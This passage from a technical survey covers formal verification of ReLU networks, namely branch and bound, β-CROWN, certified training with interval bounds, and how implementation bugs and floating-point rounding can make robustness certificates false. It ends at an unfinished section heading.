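Splitting removes the relaxation error one neuron at a time. If a verifier treats z ≥ 0 and z ≤ 0 as two cases, the ReLU is exactly linear in each, with h = z in the first and h = 0 in the second. Branch and bound organises these splits so that the verifier makes them only where the bounds are too loose:

1. Start a list of open cases with one entry, the whole input region with no extra conditions.
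2. Take a case from the list and compute a bound for it, with exact formulas for the neurons already split. If the bound proves the claim there, close the case.
3. Otherwise, run the network on a promising input, such as the one where the linear bound is worst. If it violates the claim, stop with the verdict "violated".
4. If neither happens, choose an undecided neuron and add two cases to the list, one with z ≥ 0 and one with z ≤ 0.
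5. When the list is empty, return "holds".

The method is sound because every input of a case belongs to at least one of the two cases that replace it. It is complete because each split leaves fewer undecided neurons. Once none remain, the network is affine on the case, and a linear program either proves the claim there or finds a counterexample. Baader and colleagues credit the general framework to Bunel and colleagues (2020). Later verifiers mostly differ from it in how they compute the bounds.

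To prove that the worked network's margin stays below 2, the method needs two rounds of splitting.

| Case | Linear upper bound on m | Largest value on the square |
|---|---|---|
| No split | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| z1 ≥ 0 | (x1 + x2)/2 + 1.5 | 2.5 |
| z1 ≤ 0 | −(x1 + x2)/2 + 1.5 | 2.5 |
| z1 ≥ 0, z2 ≥ 0 | x1 + 0.5 | 1.5 |
| z1 ≥ 0, z2 ≤ 0 | x2 + 0.5 | 1.5 |
| z1 ≤ 0, z2 ≥ 0 | −x2 + 0.5 | 1.5 |
| z1 ≤ 0, z2 ≤ 0 | −x1 + 0.5 | 1.5 |

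The first split leaves the bound at 2.5 in both cases, because the second neuron still has the full interval [−2, 2] and can take either sign. The bound drops only after both splits, when it becomes exact in all four cases.

A verifier can split the input region instead of the neurons. Cutting the square into left and right halves tightens the intervals and lowers the bound to about 2.17. Cutting it into quarters lowers the bound to 2, which still does not prove that the margin is below 2. In the upper right corner of the square, a smaller square of radius r has the bound 1.5 + r, because z2 remains undecided there. The bound therefore approaches the true maximum as r shrinks, but never reaches it. Input splitting suits networks with few inputs, since halving each of d inputs produces 2ᵈ boxes.

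### Putting the sign of a split neuron into the bound

Each case comes with a condition on the inputs, such as z1 ≥ 0. The upper bounds in the table ignore these conditions and take the maximum over the whole square, which happens to be enough. For lower bounds it isn't. With z1 ≥ 0 and h1 = z1, the margin is h2 + x2 + 0.5, and a lower line of slope α for h2 gives

m ≥ α·x1 + (1 − α)·x2 + 0.5.

This falls to −0.5 over the whole square for every α between 0 and 1, whereas slopes of 1/2 gave 0.5 before the split. The bound is worse because the formula h1 = z1 is wrong where z1 is negative, and the minimum lies in that part of the square. Splitting the second neuron as well does not help, since each of the four formulas in the table also falls to −0.5 somewhere on the square.

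The remedy is a multiplier β ≥ 0 for each split. On the case z1 ≥ 0, the product β·z1 is never negative, so m ≥ m − β·z1. A lower bound for m − β·z1 over the whole square is therefore a valid lower bound for m on that case. Subtracting β·z1 = β(x1 + x2) gives

m ≥ (α − β)·x1 + (1 − α − β)·x2 + 0.5,

and with α = β = 1/2 both coefficients vanish, which restores the bound of 0.5. For the case z1 ≤ 0 the verifier adds β·z1 instead, and the same two values again give 0.5.

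Wang, Zhang and colleagues introduced this method in 2021 under the name β-CROWN. It changes only one step of back-substitution. When the procedure reaches the layer of a split neuron, it subtracts β from the coefficient of z if the case has z ≥ 0, and adds β if the case has z ≤ 0. The last step is still a simple minimum over the box. Gradient ascent tunes the multipliers β together with the slopes α, and the projection keeps each β at or above zero. Any such β gives a valid bound, so the verifier can stop the ascent early without losing soundness.

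The multipliers also ensure that a split cannot make the best available bound worse. In the case z1 ≥ 0, the exact formula and the multiplier combine to (1 − β)z1. Values of β between 0 and 1 give every lower line that was available before the split, and values above 1 give new ones. For fixed intervals, the best α and β give the same bound as a linear program whose constraints include the triangles and the sign conditions. If the conditions of a case contradict one another, raising the multipliers increases the bound without limit, so the case can be discarded.

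### Choosing which neuron to split

The order of the splits does not affect soundness, but it can greatly change the number of cases. One rule that takes little compute estimates how much error each undecided neuron's relaxation adds to the current bound, then splits the neuron with the largest estimate. When a lower bound uses a neuron's upper line, the estimate is u|l|/(u + |l|) times the absolute value of the neuron's coefficient, which is the most error the line can add.

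The earlier network with two hidden layers from Marzari and colleagues shows how much the choice of neuron to split matters. Its true minimum is −33. IBP's intervals leave three neurons undecided, and with the best slope in the last pass, the lower bound is −40.7. The table shows the effect of splitting each of the three, using the best slopes and multipliers and keeping the other intervals unchanged.

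| Neuron split | Estimated error | Bound if z ≥ 0 | Bound if z ≤ 0 | Overall lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q1, second layer | 31.5 | −36.75 | 0 | −36.75 |
| p1, first layer | 4.4 | −39.75 | −31.5 | −39.75 |
| p2, first layer | lower line only | −40.7 | −40.7 | −40.7 |

The overall bound is the lower of the two cases. The rule picks q1, which gives the largest improvement. In the case q1 ≥ 0, splitting p1 next gives −33 for p1 ≥ 0 and 0 for p1 ≤ 0. The bound is then exact after three closed cases, without splitting p2, although three undecided neurons allow up to eight patterns.

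Recomputing the hidden intervals after a split can improve the bound further. If p1 ≤ 0, then r1 = 0, so q1 = −2·r2 cannot be positive and the neuron with pre-activation q1 is inactive. This raises the bound in that case from −31.5 to 0. Recomputing the intervals for every case takes time, however, so it is worthwhile only if the gains are large enough.

The estimate uses only numbers that back-substitution has already produced, but it can be misleading. A more careful rule makes a short list of promising neurons, tries splitting each one, and keeps the split whose weaker case improves most. This takes several bound computations for each decision. In the worked network, both rules rank z1 and z2 equally, because the two neurons have the same estimated error for the upper bound and a trial split of either one leaves that bound at 2.5. A verifier that gave up when a split brought no immediate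 improvement would miss the proof.

### Time limits and unfinished searches

A complete search can still take far too long to be practical. Salman and colleagues tested the mixed-integer solver, which also searches over neuron states. On a normally trained network with only 200 hidden neurons, it left about 41% of the test images undecided after an hour each at ε = 0.05, and about 3% at ε = 0.02. It settled every image for the networks trained with the linear bound.

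The top two verifiers in VNN-COMP 2024 and 2025 are both built on auto_LiRPA and still use linear bounds of the kind described here. Their rankings do not measure how many claims they cannot verify.

Combining the two remedies can let more searches finish, because tighter bounds inside each case reduce the number of splits needed. Mao and colleagues prove that, in the worst order of splits, branch and bound never needs more cases with their layer-by-layer joint relaxation than with single-neuron bounds, and they give an example where it needs exponentially fewer. But each case takes longer to bound, so having fewer cases may not save time. They also write that all existing branch-and-bound methods use single-neuron bounds, but they cite a 2022 paper by Ferrari and colleagues on branch and bound guided by multi-neuron relaxation.

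In the worked network, the inequalities of Tjandraatmadja and colleagues save a round of splitting. Used alone, they leave the upper bound at 2.5, as does splitting z1 alone, but together they give the exact answer. If z1 ≥ 0, the margin is h2 + x2 + 0.5, and h2 ≤ 1 − x2 makes it at most 1.5. If z1 ≤ 0, the margin is h2 − x1 + 0.5, and h2 ≤ x1 + 1 makes it at most 1.5. Neither case needs another split, so the verifier computes three bounds instead of seven.

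## Training a network so that the bounds are tight

Certified training adjusts a network's weights so that a simple bound comes close to the true margin, whereas tighter relaxations and splitting leave the weights unchanged. It makes the bound part of the loss, the number that training is meant to reduce.

### The interval bound as a loss

Classifiers usually train with the cross-entropy loss. If the correct class has the margins m₁, m₂ and so on over its rivals at some input, the loss there is

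ℓ = ln(1 + Σ exp(−mⱼ)).

The loss falls whenever a margin rises. Replacing each mⱼ with a certified lower bound for the whole region therefore gives an upper bound on the loss at every input in the region. Gowal and colleagues compute this upper bound from worst-case scores, using the lower end of the correct class's interval and the upper end of each rival's. Merging the last layer with the margin calculation gives tighter margin bounds to use in the same formula.

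In the worked network with ε = 1, the worst-case scores are A = 3.5 and B = 6, so the loss is ln(1 + e^2.5), or about 2.58. The loss is about 0.97 with the merged bound of −0.5 and about 0.47 with the true minimum margin of 0.5.

Training also requires the derivative of this loss with respect to every weight. Tsay points out that the interval rules consist of affine maps and maxima, like an ordinary forward pass, so standard software can differentiate them. For example, let w be the weight of h3 in the margin, currently −1, with all other weights fixed. For w between −1 and 0, IBP's merged lower bound is 3w + 2.5, while the true minimum, at the origin, is 2w + 2.5.

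| w | IBP lower bound | True minimum | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| −0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |

Gradient descent raises w because that raises the bound. At w = −0.8 IBP certifies class A, and at w = 0 its bound is exact. But raising w also changes the function the network computes. The margin was max(|x1|, |x2|) + 0.5 before, and at w = 0 it is max(|x1|, |x2|) + x1 + 2.5. If classifying inputs elsewhere correctly requires the old function, the network will misclassify some of them.

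Gowal and colleagues therefore mix the two losses:

κ·(ordinary loss) + (1 − κ)·(worst-case loss).

They start with κ = 1 and lower it gradually, usually to 1/2. They also start with ε = 0 and raise it slowly to the training radius, which their tests showed to be necessary. A likely reason is that IBP's boxes are very large in an untrained deep network. With ten classes, a network that gives every class the same score has a loss of ln 10, about 2.3, while a margin bound of −100 gives a loss of at least 100. So if training started at the full radius, gradient descent could greatly reduce the loss by making the network ignore its input. The training radius can also be larger than the radius to be certified. For digits at ε = 0.1, the network with the lowest certified error was trained at ε = 0.2.

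Even with such schedules, IBP training can be unstable. *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) reports that training on the interval loss alone often diverges. Its method starts with margin bounds from the hybrid CROWN-IBP, which are tighter early in training, and gradually replaces them with IBP's. For colour photographs at ε = 2/255, this reduced the share of test images that IBP could not certify from 55.88% to 46.03%.

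### The results of 2018

Gowal and colleagues trained networks with interval bounds and lowered the best certified error, the share of test images that a method fails to certify, from 19.32% to 8.05% for digits at ε = 0.3, and from 78.22% to 67.96% for colour photographs at ε = 8/255. Researchers had widely assumed that certified training needed tighter bounds than intervals. For the photographs at ε = 2/255, the training method of Wong and colleagues, based on linear bounds, still did better.

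Speed was a large part of IBP's advantage. IBP took 3.5 seconds per pass through the digits, compared with 8.5 seconds for training on PGD attacks. The method of Wong and colleagues was the much slower competitor in the earlier timings. IBP's speed allowed Gowal and colleagues to train larger networks and try more settings.

They then compared IBP's own certificates with those of a mixed-integer solver on the same IBP-trained networks.

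| Data | ε | Error certified by IBP | Error certified by the solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.1 | 2.92% | 2.23% |
| Digits | 0.2 | 4.53% | 4.48% |
| Digits | 0.3 | 8.21% | 8.05% |
| Digits | 0.4 | 15.01% | 14.88% |
| Colour photographs | 2/255 | 55.88% | 49.98% |
| Colour photographs | 8/255 | 68.44% | 67.96% |
| House numbers | 0.01 | 39.35% | 37.60% |

In most rows, IBP certifies nearly every image that the solver can, but at 2/255 it misses images amounting to about 6% of the test set. The true gaps could be slightly larger, because the solver fell back on a linear program after ten minutes on an image, and any image still unsettled counted as an error.

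Gowal and colleagues also trained a network on ImageNet images reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. At ε = 1/255, IBP certified about 6% of the test images, compared with the 0.1% that a classifier always predicting the same one of the 1,000 classes would achieve. The network misclassified 84% of unaltered images, compared with 49% for a network of the same design trained in the ordinary way.

### What changes inside the network

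Interval training leaves fewer neurons undecided. Lyu, Guo and colleagues (2021) found in *Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* that most neurons of an IBP-trained network for colour photographs were inactive at ε = 2/255, while more than 95% were undecided in a normally trained network. Mao and colleagues, in their study of interval training, put the usual share of undecided neurons in certified-training research at about 1%.

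An inactive neuron passes on the interval [0, 0], so no change in the input gets through it. This tightens the bound, but Lyu and colleagues point out that the gradient is also zero, which can stop the neuron from learning, and that a network whose hidden outputs are mostly zero can represent less. They tried replacing the ReLU with a ramp that becomes flat again above an adjustable height, so a neuron can block changes without outputting zero. At 8/255, their best variant lowered the error certified by IBP from 70.8% to 67.3% and the ordinary error from 58.4% to 55.3%.

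The weights change as well. Mao and colleagues measure this with the ratio introduced earlier, the width of the smallest possible output box divided by the width of the IBP box. For a small convolutional network, interval training at growing radii raised the ratio to 0.98, while training on PGD attacks barely affected it. They also prove that, to first order, reducing the part of the loss due to the region cannot lower the ratio in networks without ReLUs. The proof assumes, among other conditions, that the ratio is the same for every pair of input and output.

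Requiring a ratio of 1 severely restricts the network. In a two-layer network without ReLUs or zero weights, the earlier condition for exact bounds requires all paths from each input to each output to have the same sign. A path's sign is the product of the signs of its two weights. Each output's pattern of signs across the inputs must therefore be the same as the first output's or its exact reverse. With ten inputs and ten outputs, this leaves 19 of the 100 signs free. The map T from the ten-layer example has the patterns (+, +) and (+, −), so no such network can compute it with exact interval bounds.

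Extra width can partly make up for this restriction. When Mao and colleagues trained networks of 3 to 13 layers at 2/255, the share of training images certified by IBP peaked at seven layers, while widening a seven-layer network kept raising that share. They write that greater width improved certified accuracy on test images in all settings, although in their results doubling the width of the IBP-trained network at 8/255 lowered it from 34.17% to 33.98%.

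### Why CROWN can be looser than IBP here

Methods that usually give tighter bounds than IBP can fail on a network that IBP certifies easily. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues computed certified errors for IBP-trained networks in three ways.

| Data | ε | IBP | CROWN | Parallel lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.1 | 5.83% | 7.05% | 8.90% |
| Digits | 0.3 | 10.68% | 65.26% | 97.77% |
| Colour photographs | 2/255 | 58.75% | 60.83% | 62.94% |
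| Colour photographs | 8/255 | 73.34% | 82.68% | 91.44% |

Lyu and colleagues trace this to CROWN's adaptive rule, which often gives the lower line a slope of 1 and so allows negative outputs. Interval training reduces IBP's error, but its loss does not penalize errors from other lines. With every lower slope at 0, back-substitution is always at least as tight as IBP, as shown earlier.

They tested the explanation with CROWN-IBP, because full CROWN needed about half an hour per image on their network. At 8/255, the adaptive rule gave a certified error of 85.66% and an average margin bound of −12.0. With slopes of 0, the error was 70.01% and the average margin bound was 2.15, slightly better than IBP's 70.10% and 2.13. The paper reports a sample of 100 images, which cannot produce an error of 70.01%, so the sample size is unclear. The gain over IBP is tiny because linear bounds and intervals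 treat inactive neurons identically.

On normally trained networks, Lyu and colleagues found that the adaptive rule usually gives tighter bounds than slopes of 0. If it is unclear how a network was trained, a verifier should therefore try both, or tune the slopes.

### Penalising undecided neurons directly

To make exact verification easier, Xiao and colleagues (2019) add a training penalty that reduces the number of undecided neurons, which leaves a mixed-integer solver with fewer cases to consider. A simple penalty of this kind is −l·u, which is positive exactly when a neuron is undecided. For the interval [−1, 3] it equals 3, and raising l by a small amount reduces it three times as much as lowering u by the same amount, so gradient descent mostly pushes the neuron towards being active.

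Unlike the interval loss, such a penalty does not bound the worst-case loss, so the certified accuracy is unknown until the solver runs. Gowal and colleagues quote a certified error of 4.40% for this method on digits at ε = 0.1, compared with 2.23% for IBP training, with almost the same ordinary error. The comparison is rough because the networks differ. The approach has since been used for purposes other than robustness. Tsay's penalties, described earlier, cut solving times by a factor of up to 10,000 for networks that approximate mathematical functions.

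### Why looser bounds can train better networks

*Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) reports that training with IBP gives higher certified and ordinary accuracy than training with more precise methods such as DeepPoly. This is surprising, because a tighter bound penalizes the network less for errors that the bound itself introduces. Part of the explanation is that a bound's looseness on an arbitrary network matters little if training makes the bound tight. This explains how IBP can succeed, but not why tighter bounds do worse, since training could improve them in the same way.

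*On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021), by Jovanović and colleagues, attributes the difference to two further properties of the bound, continuity and sensitivity. A bound is continuous if a small change in the weights never makes it jump. For example, suppose an undecided neuron has z between b − 2 and b + 2, where b is its bias, and the output is again f = h − 0.1z. For b just below 0, the adaptive rule sets the lower slope to 0 and the bound on f is about −0.2. For b just above 0, the slope is 1 and the bound is about −1.8. In both cases, the true minimum is 0 and IBP gives about −0.2. Gradient descent uses only the gradient of the loss at the current weights, so it can't account for the jump.

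Continuity cannot fully explain why the training method of Wong and colleagues does worse than IBP at larger radii, since the slope u/(u − l) of the parallel lines it uses changes smoothly. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing* treats sensitivity, which is how strongly the bound reacts to small changes of the weights, as a sign of many local minima. IBP's bound is affine in the weights of any one layer, as long as no weight changes sign and no neuron changes state. With parallel lines, each slope is a fraction that depends on the weights of all earlier layers, and back-substitution multiplies these fractions together.

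*On the Paradox of Certified Training* compares many relaxations, but these differ in several ways at once, and modifying a relaxation to improve one property often made another worse. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing* provides a more direct test. It keeps the tight bound and smooths the loss by averaging it over small random changes to the weights, which turns a jump like the one above into a ramp that gradient descent can follow. With smoothing, tight relaxations surpassed the best earlier methods on the same architecture in many settings. This is good evidence that the difficulty lies in optimising tight bounds.

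In 2019, Zhang and colleagues suggested another cause: training with linear bounds restricts the weights too much. They trained a small digit classifier while raising ε from 0 to 0.3. With the method of Wong and colleagues, the size of the second layer's weights did not grow, and at about ε = 0.2 it began to shrink slightly as the certified error rose. With CROWN-IBP, the weights kept growing. Zhang and colleagues call their explanation a conjecture, and results from one network are not enough to tell whether the small weights caused the errors.

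The puzzle also depends on the radius. Mao and colleagues report the following figures for a four-layer network for colour photographs. COLT trains with tighter relaxations and no intervals, IBP-R uses intervals only as a weak penalty, and SABR applies IBP to a smaller box around an attacked input.

| Training | Ratio, 2/255 | Ordinary accuracy | Certified | Ratio, 8/255 | Ordinary accuracy | Certified |
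|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.001 | 81.2% | – | 0.007 | 69.3% | – |
| COLT | 0.009 | 78.4% | 60.7% | 0.057 | 51.7% | 26.7% |
| IBP-R | 0.033 | 78.2% | 62.0% | 0.124 | 51.4% | 27.9% |
| SABR | 0.182 | 75.6% | 57.7% | 0.950 | 48.2% | 31.2% |
| IBP | 0.803 | 63.0% | 51.3% | 0.977 | 42.2% | 31.0% |

At 8/255 IBP certifies more images than COLT, but at 2/255 COLT is ahead by more than nine percentage points. The accuracies for COLT and IBP-R come from earlier papers, so small differences mean little, but the gap at 2/255 is large. At both radii, ordinary accuracy falls as the ratio rises. The network with the highest certified accuracy at 2/255 has a ratio of only 0.033, since a verifier that splits neurons can make up for loose intervals.

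### Mixing attacks with intervals

Recent methods therefore use only as much of the interval loss as the later verification needs. MTL-IBP trains on a weighted sum of the loss at an attacked input, which is at most the true worst-case loss, and the IBP loss, which is at least the true worst-case loss. The sum can be above or below the worst-case loss, so it cannot certify the network during training. This does not affect the final certificate, because a sound verifier computes it on the finished network. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) describes the resulting practice, in which training usually uses IBP and verifiers use tighter linear bounds.

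*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) adds a teacher, a network of the same design already trained on PGD attacks. Its method, AD-CERT, trains a second network to give attacked inputs the class probabilities that the teacher gives the original inputs, and adds a weighted IBP loss. As the weight of the IBP loss was lowered from 0.05 to 0.0005, ordinary accuracy rose throughout, while certified accuracy rose at first and then fell sharply.

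The table compares AD-CERT with well-tuned IBP training on seven-layer convolutional networks. Melis and colleagues verified their own networks with α,β-CROWN, which combines tuned linear bounds with branch and bound. They took the IBP figures from CTBench, a common benchmark for certified training. TinyImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

| Data | ε | IBP, ordinary | IBP, certified | AD-CERT, ordinary | AD-CERT, no attack found | AD-CERT, certified | Teacher, ordinary |
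|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.1 | 98.87% | 98.26% | 99.25% | 98.55% | 98.53% | 99.47% |
| Digits | 0.3 | 98.54% | 93.80% | 98.85% | 94.64% | 93.98% | 99.43% |
| Colour photographs | 2/255 | 67.49% | 55.99% | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% | 88.67% |
| Colour photographs | 8/255 | 48.51% | 35.28% | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% | 73.55% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 26.77% | 19.82% | 40.06% | 31.14% | 28.19% | 46.78% |

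For digits, the certifiable network's ordinary accuracy is now less than one percentage point below the teacher's. For colour photographs at 8/255 the gap is almost 20 points, and the certified accuracy is only slightly above what IBP alone achieves. Progress since 2018 is much clearer at 2/255, where certified accuracy has risen from about 50% in the experiments of Gowal and colleagues to 65%.

Melis and colleagues report the highest certified accuracy among ReLU networks in all five settings, but small differences between methods should be read with caution. De Palma's CC-Dist, which also uses a teacher, has a published certified accuracy of 64.60% and ordinary accuracy of 81.55% at 2/255. When Melis and colleagues trained it with their own teacher, its certified accuracy was 59.80%, a drop almost ten times as large as AD-CERT's lead over the published figure. They acknowledge that more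 tuning might close some of this gap. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) draws on multi-objective optimisation, which searches for settings that do well on several measures at once. This is useful because one method can lead in certified accuracy and another in ordinary accuracy. At 8/255, SortNet has the highest certified accuracy in the comparison, 40.39%. It does not use ReLUs, and its design limits how fast its outputs can change.

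No sound method can certify an image on which an attack succeeds, so certified accuracy cannot exceed the fraction of images that survive attack. For AD-CERT, that fraction is at most 3.3 points above the certified accuracy, so a better verifier could improve these results only a little. For the teachers, however, α,β-CROWN could not verify any of the first ten images in 1,000 seconds each, although at 2/255 the attacks failed on 72% of test images.

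## Checking that a certificate is sound

The soundness proofs concern a method, but a certificate comes from a program that implements the method in rounded arithmetic. Even if the mathematics is right, a programming or rounding error can make the program return "holds" for a false claim.

In VNN-COMP 2023, the verifier Marabou reported success on every instance of a vision transformer benchmark. According to Zhou and colleagues, this result later proved unsound because of problems in the use of an external solver. No entrant had found a counterexample to these claims, so comparing the entrants' answers could not expose the error.

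### Three implementation errors

A lower bound needs the upper line wherever an undecided neuron has a negative coefficient. Suppose a program uses the lower line everywhere, and consider the false claim that the worked network's margin stays below 1. This means showing that

1 − m = 0.5 + x1 − h1 − h2

is positive. Lower lines of slope 1/2 turn the right-hand side into 0.5 + x1 − x1 = 0.5, so the program certifies the claim, although the margin at the corner (1, 1) is 1.5. To detect the error, evaluate the linear formula at sample inputs and compare it with the network. At (1, 1) the formula gives 0.5, while 1 − m is −0.5. This is a stricter test than comparing only the final minimum, because a faulty formula can exceed the true function at some inputs and still have a low enough minimum.

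Another error is to draw the lines from intervals computed for a smaller region. This can happen when a program reuses stored intervals while searching for the largest certifiable radius, or when branch and bound passes intervals from one case to another. With the intervals for radius 0.25, z1 and z2 both get [−0.5, 0.5], and the upper lines give an upper bound of 1 on the margin over the whole square, although the exact maximum is 1.5. With the intervals for radius 0.5, the same faulty program returns the correct maximum by coincidence. The fault can then be detected only by checking the hidden neurons. At (1, 1), z1 equals 2, which is outside the interval [−1, 1] used for it.

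The third error is applying ε in the wrong units. Image classifiers usually subtract a mean from each pixel and divide by a standard deviation before the first layer. If the standard deviation is 0.25, a change of ε in a pixel becomes a change of 4ε in the network's input. A program that applies ε = 8/255 to the normalised input therefore certifies changes of only 2/255 in the picture. The certificate is valid for this smaller region, so tests that use the same region will all pass. Signs of the error are surprisingly high certified accuracy, or an attack that succeeds when its limits are set in pixel units. A direct test preprocesses two copies of the image, one with every pixel raised by ε and one with every pixel lowered by ε, and checks that both lie in the verifier's input box.

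George and colleagues describe similar mismatches between programs. A verifier usually analyses an exported copy of the network, and the export may record only the operations executed in one run. The copy may also pad images differently from the original. A certificate computed with the wrong padding can be valid for the copy without applying to the original network.

### Tests that expose errors

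Every interval must satisfy l ≤ u, except in a split case whose conditions contradict each other. A program that multiplies the radius by W instead of |W| can break this rule. On the square, it gives a neuron with pre-activation −x1 − x2 the radius −2, so the lower bound is 2 and the upper bound is −2. The check should accept an interval only if l ≤ u is true, rather than whenever l > u is false, because failed calculations can produce the special value NaN ("not a number"), for which both comparisons are false. For the same reason, the verdict should be "holds" only if the test "bound > 0" succeeds.

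When ε = 0, the input region is a single point, and the verifier must reproduce the forward pass. Both ends of every interval should equal the neuron's pre-activation, and the bound should equal the margin. At (0.2, −0.6), for example, the program must return 1.1. The comparison should use the deployed network's own output, since the verifier's copy may contain an export error. This test checks the weights, biases and preprocessing, but not the linear bounds for undecided neurons, because no neuron is undecided at a single point.

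Activations from sample inputs must lie inside their intervals, but random inputs are a weak test of this. If a neuron adds 3,072 inputs, each within ε of zero, the correct interval has radius 3,072ε, but the sum of uniformly random inputs has a standard deviation of only 32ε. An interval one tenth of the correct width would still contain practically every sample. A better test for a first-layer neuron uses the corner of the input box that matches the signs of the weights, where the pre-activation must equal its upper bound u apart from rounding. For deeper neurons, gradient steps on the input can push one pre-activation at a time towards its limits.

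A certificate is sound only if no attack can succeed inside the certified region. Attacks can miss counterexamples, so the benchmark of Zhou and colleagues provides a stricter test by planting them in some instances. These planted counterexamples exposed errors in three established verifiers, α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT. Other instances have no planted counterexample, so developers cannot assume that every claim is false. In the version described in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), however, every instance has a counterexample, so any "holds" verdict probably indicates a bug.

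### Rounding in the verifier

A computer stores most real numbers only approximately. In float32, a common format with 24 significant binary digits, rounding can change the result of one operation by about one part in 17 million. This can make a valid line invalid. For z in [−1, 2], the upper line is (2/3)(z + 1), which equals the true output of 2 at z = 2. With only three decimal digits, rounding the slope down to 0.666 would give 0.666 · 3 = 1.998 there, just below the true output. Rounding it up to 0.667 would give 2.001, and the line would remain valid.

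With outward rounding, every operation rounds its lower bound down and its upper bound up. The computed interval then contains the one that exact arithmetic would give, so the earlier soundness proofs still apply. Back-substitution also has to round its coefficients, and the safe direction depends on the sign of whatever multiplies them later. GPUPoly, a version of DeepPoly for graphics cards, therefore stores an interval for each coefficient. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (2020) reports that this doubles the memory, more than doubles the number of operations and rules out the standard linear algebra libraries. Szász and Bánhelyi describe an alternative that keeps ordinary coefficients and adds a new error term to the formula at each operation.

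### Rounding in the deployed network

If the verifier rounds its bounds outward, its proof holds for the network in exact arithmetic, but the deployed network rounds too. For plain IBP, the proof also covers a deployed network that performs the same operations in the same order and number format as the verifier. Rounding to the nearest number cannot move a result past a bound that the format can represent, so each rounded result stays inside its interval.

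This protection fails if the network adds numbers in a different order from the verifier. Suppose both keep three significant digits and add 1.00, 0.004, 0.004 and 0.002. If the verifier adds the three small numbers first, it gets 0.010 and then 1.01 without any rounding, so its interval is [1.01, 1.01]. If the network starts from 1.00, each new sum rounds back to 1.00, so its result is outside the interval.

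Deployed systems change the order of operations for many reasons, including parallel sums, merged operations and variations in scheduling (*TAO*, 2025). Changing the number format matters even more. In float16, which many systems use for speed, the relative error of an operation can reach about 1 in 2,000.

Back-substitution needs an extra allowance even when the order of summation is the same, because it replaces each z by an exact weighted sum, while the deployed network's z also contains a rounding error. GPUPoly allows for this error, and for changes in order, by moving the terms of every sum to the next representable number in the direction that widens the bounds.

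### Certificates that rounding made false

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) tested the mixed-integer verifier of Tjeng and colleagues against five implementations of the same networks. They used altered images for which the verifier's claim only just held. In 82 of 320 combinations of image and implementation, they found a permitted input that the implementation misclassified. The implementation with the largest numerical errors failed in 32 of 64 attempts.

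CROWN certified 29 of the 32 original digit images but none of the altered ones. Its bounds were loose enough to prevent false certificates on these images. Jia and Rinard obtained false certificates from CROWN only when they could also choose the network's architecture and weights.

Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, showed that an adversary can design a network with hidden behaviour that the same mixed-integer verifier misses. A very small change to the weights defeats this attack, but they expect other attacks to be possible. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) reports violations of certified radii for unaltered test images.

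*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) tests a certifier that has a formal correctness proof and calculates in exact fractions. The certifier computes an upper bound on how fast the margin can change with straight-line distance from the input. For ordinary networks in float32, Murray found false certificates only at radii between about 4·10⁻⁸ and 2·10⁻⁶. At the usual radii, a search among ordinary 8-bit images found none. After an adversarial change to the weights of a digit classifier, the certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images at the usual radius, and the search refuted 24 of those certificates. The change lowered the network's accuracy only from 98.40% to 98.33%. After a similar change to a network for colour photographs, the search refuted 370 certificates, or 7.9%. These counts are minimums, since the search can miss counterexamples.

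The practical risk from rounding depends heavily on who supplied the network. If the user trained it in the ordinary way, rounding is unlikely to matter unless the certified bound is very close to zero. If it came from an untrusted source, a certificate that ignores rounding gives no reliable protection. Reducing the claimed radius slightly, say from 0.1 to 0.09999, does not solve this problem because, as Jia and Rinard point out, the size of the error depends on the network, and an adversary can increase it.

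### What it costs to allow for rounding

Murray's remedy is to bound separately how far the rounded outputs can be from the exact ones anywhere in the region, then require the margin to exceed that bound as well. The table compares this method with DeepPoly, as GPUPoly computes it, by the share of test images that the network classified correctly and each method certified.

| Data | DeepPoly, real arithmetic | DeepPoly, float32 | Murray, real arithmetic | Murray, float32 |
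|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 97.09% | 96.73% | 95.40% | 95.31% |
| Clothing | 49.43% | 17.49% | 79.54% | 79.08% |
| Colour photographs | 41.26% | 3.00% | 35.95% | 27.52% |
| Letters and digits, all classes | 74.46% | 52.13% | 75.37% | 75.01% |
| Letters and digits, balanced | 54.54% | 0.69% | 71.25% | 70.06% |

The float32 column for DeepPoly comes from a calculation that allows too little for rounding error. GPUPoly's own float32 setting certified almost nothing on four of the five networks. It adds a rounding allowance to each product, and these allowances compound through the layers, whereas Murray's method adds a single term to the margin. At float64, which has 53 significant binary digits, neither method lost any certificates.

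The two methods certified different regions. Murray's are balls, and DeepPoly's are smaller boxes, which are easier to certify. But three of the networks come from earlier work on Murray's type of certificate, which may favour that method. These differences make the losses within each method more informative than the comparison between methods.

Other remedies change the network's arithmetic. Jia and Rinard suggest quantised networks, whose values are multiples of a fixed step. Rounding to the nearest step can then remove small numerical errors completely. Most verifiers use no remedy. Murray lists α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT among those that assume real arithmetic for both the network and their own calculations.

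### Certificates that a second program can check

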